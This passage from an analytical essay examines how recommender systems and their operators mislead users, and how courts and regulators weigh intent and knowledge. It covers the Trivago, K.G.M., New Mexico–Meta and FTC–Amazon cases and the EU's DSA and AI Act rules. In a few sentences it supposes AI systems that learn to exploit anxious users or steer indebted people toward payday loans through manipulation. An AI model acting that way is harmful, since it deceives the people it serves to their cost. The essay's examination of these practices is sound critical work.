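A system's indifference can mislead people about themselves as well as about the world. Brown warns that opaque recommendations may lead users to draw wrong conclusions about who they are. For example, a woman who stops to look at divorce videos out of curiosity may be shown many more and begin to wonder what the app has detected about her marriage. Nobody intended to give her this idea, and the ranker may have predicted only that she would keep watching.

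The main objection to calling a ranker careless or indifferent is that it cannot care, and so should not be blamed. That objection does not apply to the people who decide what the ranker predicts and rewards, and they have alternatives. *CTRL-Rec*, for example, adds to the usual score a term for how well an item fits what the user has said she wants. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, participants felt more in control and more satisfied, and their engagement did not fall. The sample is too small to show that this would work on a large feed, but the study does show that designers can choose an objective that is not based only on predicted responses.

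## What the operator knows, and how courts and regulators judge it

The people who choose what a ranker predicts and rewards usually also see its test results and decide which version to keep. How much we blame the firm for misleading users depends partly on what its staff wanted and what they knew.

Suppose a travel site tests two labels for paid results, "Ad" and "Top pick", and finds that "Top pick" brings in 4% more revenue. A survey would show that most users take "Top pick" to mean that nobody paid for the placement. If a manager chose the label because it would hide the payment, the site designed it to mislead. If she chose it because it sounded friendlier, then saw the survey and kept the label, the site misled users knowingly. If nobody ran the survey, the site failed to check whether the label misled users.

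Proposals, instructions and messages can show that a firm designed something to mislead, because they record the reason for a choice. Proving knowledge requires a test result and evidence that the people in charge saw it. Meta's fraud scores for advertisers come close to meeting that standard. To prove a failure to check, an investigator can compare the tests a firm ran with the ones it left out. A company that tests every button for its effect on revenue would struggle to argue that asking users what the button means was too expensive.

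A rule that punishes only knowing deception gives firms a reason not to find out whether they mislead users. Under such a rule, the travel site would be safest if it never ran the survey. Rules against carelessness, or rules based only on the effect on users, remove the advantage of not knowing. Even then, a firm's own research can become evidence against it, which may discourage other firms from doing any.

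### Trivago and the cheapest room

Australian consumer law bans misleading conduct in business, even if it is unintentional. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) used this law against Trivago, which compares booking sites' prices for the same hotel room. Trivago said on its website and in television advertising that it would help users find the cheapest rate.

For each hotel, Trivago displayed one offer more prominently than the rest. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties*, the algorithm that picked this offer gave significant weight to which booking site paid Trivago the most per click. Trivago could therefore highlight a site's A$200 offer for a room that another site listed at A$180, if the more expensive site paid a higher fee.

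In January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and the Full Federal Court later dismissed its appeal. According to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*, the judge thought Trivago had not sufficiently disclosed how fees affected its ranking. Trivago had misled users about its recommendation policy, which it could have done even if every price on the page was correct.

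The court considered intention later, when it set the penalty. Justice Mark Moshinsky found that the conduct was intentional and had cost Australian users about A$30 million (The New Daily, 2022). In April 2022 he ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The company had admitted receiving about A$58 million in fees for clicks on offers that were not the cheapest.

That comparison makes the penalty look small, but Trivago would also have earned fees by highlighting the cheapest offers. Suppose only half of the A$58 million was extra income. The penalty then exceeds the A$29 million gain, but a firm that expected only a 50% chance of getting caught would expect to pay about A$22 million on average and could still profit.

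### Negligent design in Los Angeles

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, sued Meta and Google, claiming that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her as a child. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic amplification had addicted her. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care. Negligence does not require proof that anyone wanted to harm or mislead her.

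The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Meta must pay $4.2 million (70%) and Google $1.8 million (30%).

The jury also found that the companies knew their design choices were likely to be dangerous and failed to warn users, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her in its press release *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) as finding substantial evidence that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

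The failure to warn is the part of the case closest to deception. A warning could help a user who underestimates how strongly an app will hook her, as in the model of moreish content, but it would do less for someone who already knows the risk and can't stop.

Meta's lawyers said K.G.M.'s difficulties came from mental health problems that had other causes. Google's lawyers said YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media, and that she had used it less as she grew older. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied that the company had sought to increase screen time. "If you make your product better, then people will use it more," he testified, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen’s addiction to social media*. That is often true, but people can also use a product more because it has become harder to stop using.

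Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, as the Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to show how thousands of similar claims might fare. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection because Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled. The next trials should begin in March 2027, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted in Novak Jones' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

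### Misleading the public about safety

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The state's Unfair Practices Act covers false or misleading statements that a business knowingly makes in the course of trade. It applies if a statement "may, tends to or does" mislead someone, so the state has to prove that Meta made the statement knowingly but doesn't have to find a person who believed it.

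On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the Act and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). A judge then heard, without a jury, the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. Meta replied that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean water, and that teenagers also use other companies' platforms.

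Judge Bryan Biedscheid sided with the state on 6 August. He wrote that the platforms were a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this harms teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, which brought the total to $942 million. The other measures will last five years and include monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications and tighter controls on adults who contact minors (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta said it would appeal and that it had been open about how hard it is to remove harmful content.

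A separate New Mexico case, over Facebook's privacy and content policies, led to a far larger penalty. It began with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In September 2026 a jury found more than 43 million violations of the same Act, and in October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion* puts the legal maximum at $219.5 billion, or $5,000 per violation. The judge described Facebook's misstatements as intentional and systematic.

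Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican heard or saw the statements or was harmed by them (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*). Under philosophical definitions that count a message as deceptive only if it succeeds, this would be a good defence to a charge of deception. It is a weaker defence in court because of the Act's wording, but it could still affect how large a penalty an appeal court will accept.

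Both New Mexico cases punish statements that executives made about the platforms in interviews and other public settings, such as claims about safety or privacy. These statements are easier to judge than a feed because each has an author and a date, and a court can compare it with what the company knew at the time. They also affect how much users trust the company's recommendations.

### Free speech and the algorithm

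Biedscheid found a public nuisance but did not order Meta to change its algorithm. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he also did not order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay. He cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

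Kuhl had rejected the same two arguments in the K.G.M. case. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address a company's design choices, and she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). The two rulings treat autoplay and infinite scroll very differently, though they do not contradict each other outright, because one concerned damages for past harm and the other an order about how to run a feed in future. Higher courts will probably have to decide how far the protection extends.

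The distinction between design and content is clearest for a feature like autoplay, which works the same way whatever the next video is. It is much less clear for a ranker, because its function is to choose content. An order to stop favouring angry posts would affect which opinions people see, and a government could abuse the power to issue such orders.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards in a feed as a form of expression, but it expressly left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. This makes it awkward for a company to claim both that its ranker merely relays predicted clicks and that the resulting feed is the company's own speech, because the first claim weakens the second.

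Free-speech arguments also extend to disclosure laws. A court ordered Meta to comply fully with a Washington State law that requires platforms to disclose information about political advertising. A judge has put that order on hold while Meta asks the Supreme Court to review whether the law is constitutional (Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*). Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the $25 billion privacy penalty an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". That objection is weaker when a company misdescribes its own product, because US courts do not protect misleading commercial advertising as free speech.

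A settlement can go further than a court order, because the company agrees to it. In August 2026 Meta settled a federal case in which most US states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and of hiding the risks. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta must offer young users a non-personalised feed, accept an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about its safety features. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, though Novak Jones puts the states' settlements at up to $18 billion.

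Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement came before any verdict. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, had already testified at the trial that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged in public.

### Irrelevant advertisements on Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2023 antitrust complaint against Amazon describes what would, if true, be a clear case of an operator knowingly keeping a flaw in its system. The complaint alleges that Amazon filled its search results with advertisements that it had itself identified as irrelevant to the search and called "defects" internally. It also alleges that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more defects because the advertising revenue exceeded what Amazon lost by making shopping worse.

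No court has ruled on this allegation, and Amazon denies that it broke the law. The FTC does not need to prove that the advertisements deceived anyone. It presents them as a sign of monopoly power, reasoning that a shop with strong competitors would lose customers if it deliberately made its results worse. *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a judge refused on 9 October to delay the trial, which was due to start in late March 2027.

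In another lawsuit, filed on 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 state attorneys general say that Amazon deceived its advertisers. Amazon had described its auctions as second-price auctions, but the regulators allege that it secretly added minimum prices. In the earlier auction example, a hidden minimum of 90 cents would raise the winner's price per click from about 67 cents to 90, even though no rival had bid more.

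Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus* reports the FTC's claim that these surcharges reached 50% on ordinary days and 250% during major sales events. Amazon says that minimum prices reflect the value of the advertising space, that its average cost per click stayed flat after inflation, and that the lawsuit contains no evidence of harm to shoppers (NPR's *U.S. sues Amazon over its advertising prices* (2026)). Here the advertiser is the receiver, and even a professional buyer who sees every bill can't tell from the price alone whether the auction followed the stated rules.

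### The European rules

The European Union regulates feeds more directly, mainly through the Digital Services Act. The AI Act adds a ban on certain manipulative techniques.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small firms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions |
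| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | A plain explanation of the main parameters of any recommender system, and of any options to change them |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | At least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone who sells, deploys or uses an AI system | No subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |

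Article 25 does not mention intention, and the Act's preamble describes such designs as distorting people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". But the article has a large exception for practices that the EU's older laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection already cover. A shop that misleads consumers about a product will usually fall under the older consumer law, which doesn't require intention either. It is less clear how far a rule about interfaces applies to the ranking itself.

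Under Article 27, a platform must name the criteria that matter most in its recommendations and give the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several versions of a feed, it must let users switch between them easily in the place where the feed appears. The article does not require the platform to publish its exact weights or the share of its recommendations that suit users.

Article 38 gives users a right to a feed that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. The feed need not be chronological, though people often describe the right that way. A platform could comply by showing everybody in a country the same list of its most-clicked posts, which would still reward clickbait.

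Under Article 34, the largest platforms must also assess the risks of their recommender systems at least once a year. Failing to do so is itself a violation, so a firm can't protect itself by staying ignorant.

The AI Act's ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers only systems that meet all of these conditions. The technique has to be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must make a decision she would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely.

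The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anybody set out to distort people's behaviour. But the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, so if a model learned in training to exploit anxious users, its developer could argue that nobody gave it that purpose. The European Commission weakens this defence in its guidelines on the ban by recognising that systems can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it.

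The harm condition probably excludes most of what feeds and advertisements do. A misleading headline that wastes ten seconds would not meet it. A chatbot that used manipulative or deceptive techniques to steer someone in serious debt toward a payday loan would be much more likely to meet it.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because it found that selling the blue checkmark misled users about whether an account was genuine. X did not have to verify accounts, but it could not suggest that it had verified them when it had not. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. American officials attacked the decision as censorship, although the finding about the checkmark did not concern what anyone had posted.

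National courts can also apply the Act. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court heard a complaint against Meta by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find and the apps kept switching users back to the profiled one. The court's interim ruling ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember the user's choice. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender.

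### Do disclosure and feed choice change anything?

Disclosure rules rely on people noticing a disclosure and knowing what to do with it. In the chatbot experiment by Tang and colleagues, about half of the participants who were shown labelled advertisements noticed no advertising.

Noticing may not be enough either. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. Advisers who had seen the jars up close gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more. The volunteers trusted them less, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure might make a platform's managers feel freer to exaggerate, though it would not affect the software in this way.

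The evidence on non-personalised feeds is better. Guess and others gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. A chronological feed removes the engagement objective, along with any filtering of poor sources by the ranker.

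In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and others randomly assigned American X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their opinions on some political issues shifted to the right. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. According to the researchers, this is partly because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was switched off.

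This matters for Article 38, which lets people opt out of personalised ranking but does not undo what the ranking has already changed. In both experiments the researchers also chose the feed, whereas under the law users have to choose it themselves, and few may do so. At the Meta trial, the states said that very few teenagers had used "Take a Break", a feature that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had publicly promoted. The settlement's two-hour daily limit for minors is more likely to change behaviour, because it applies by default and only a parent can lift it.
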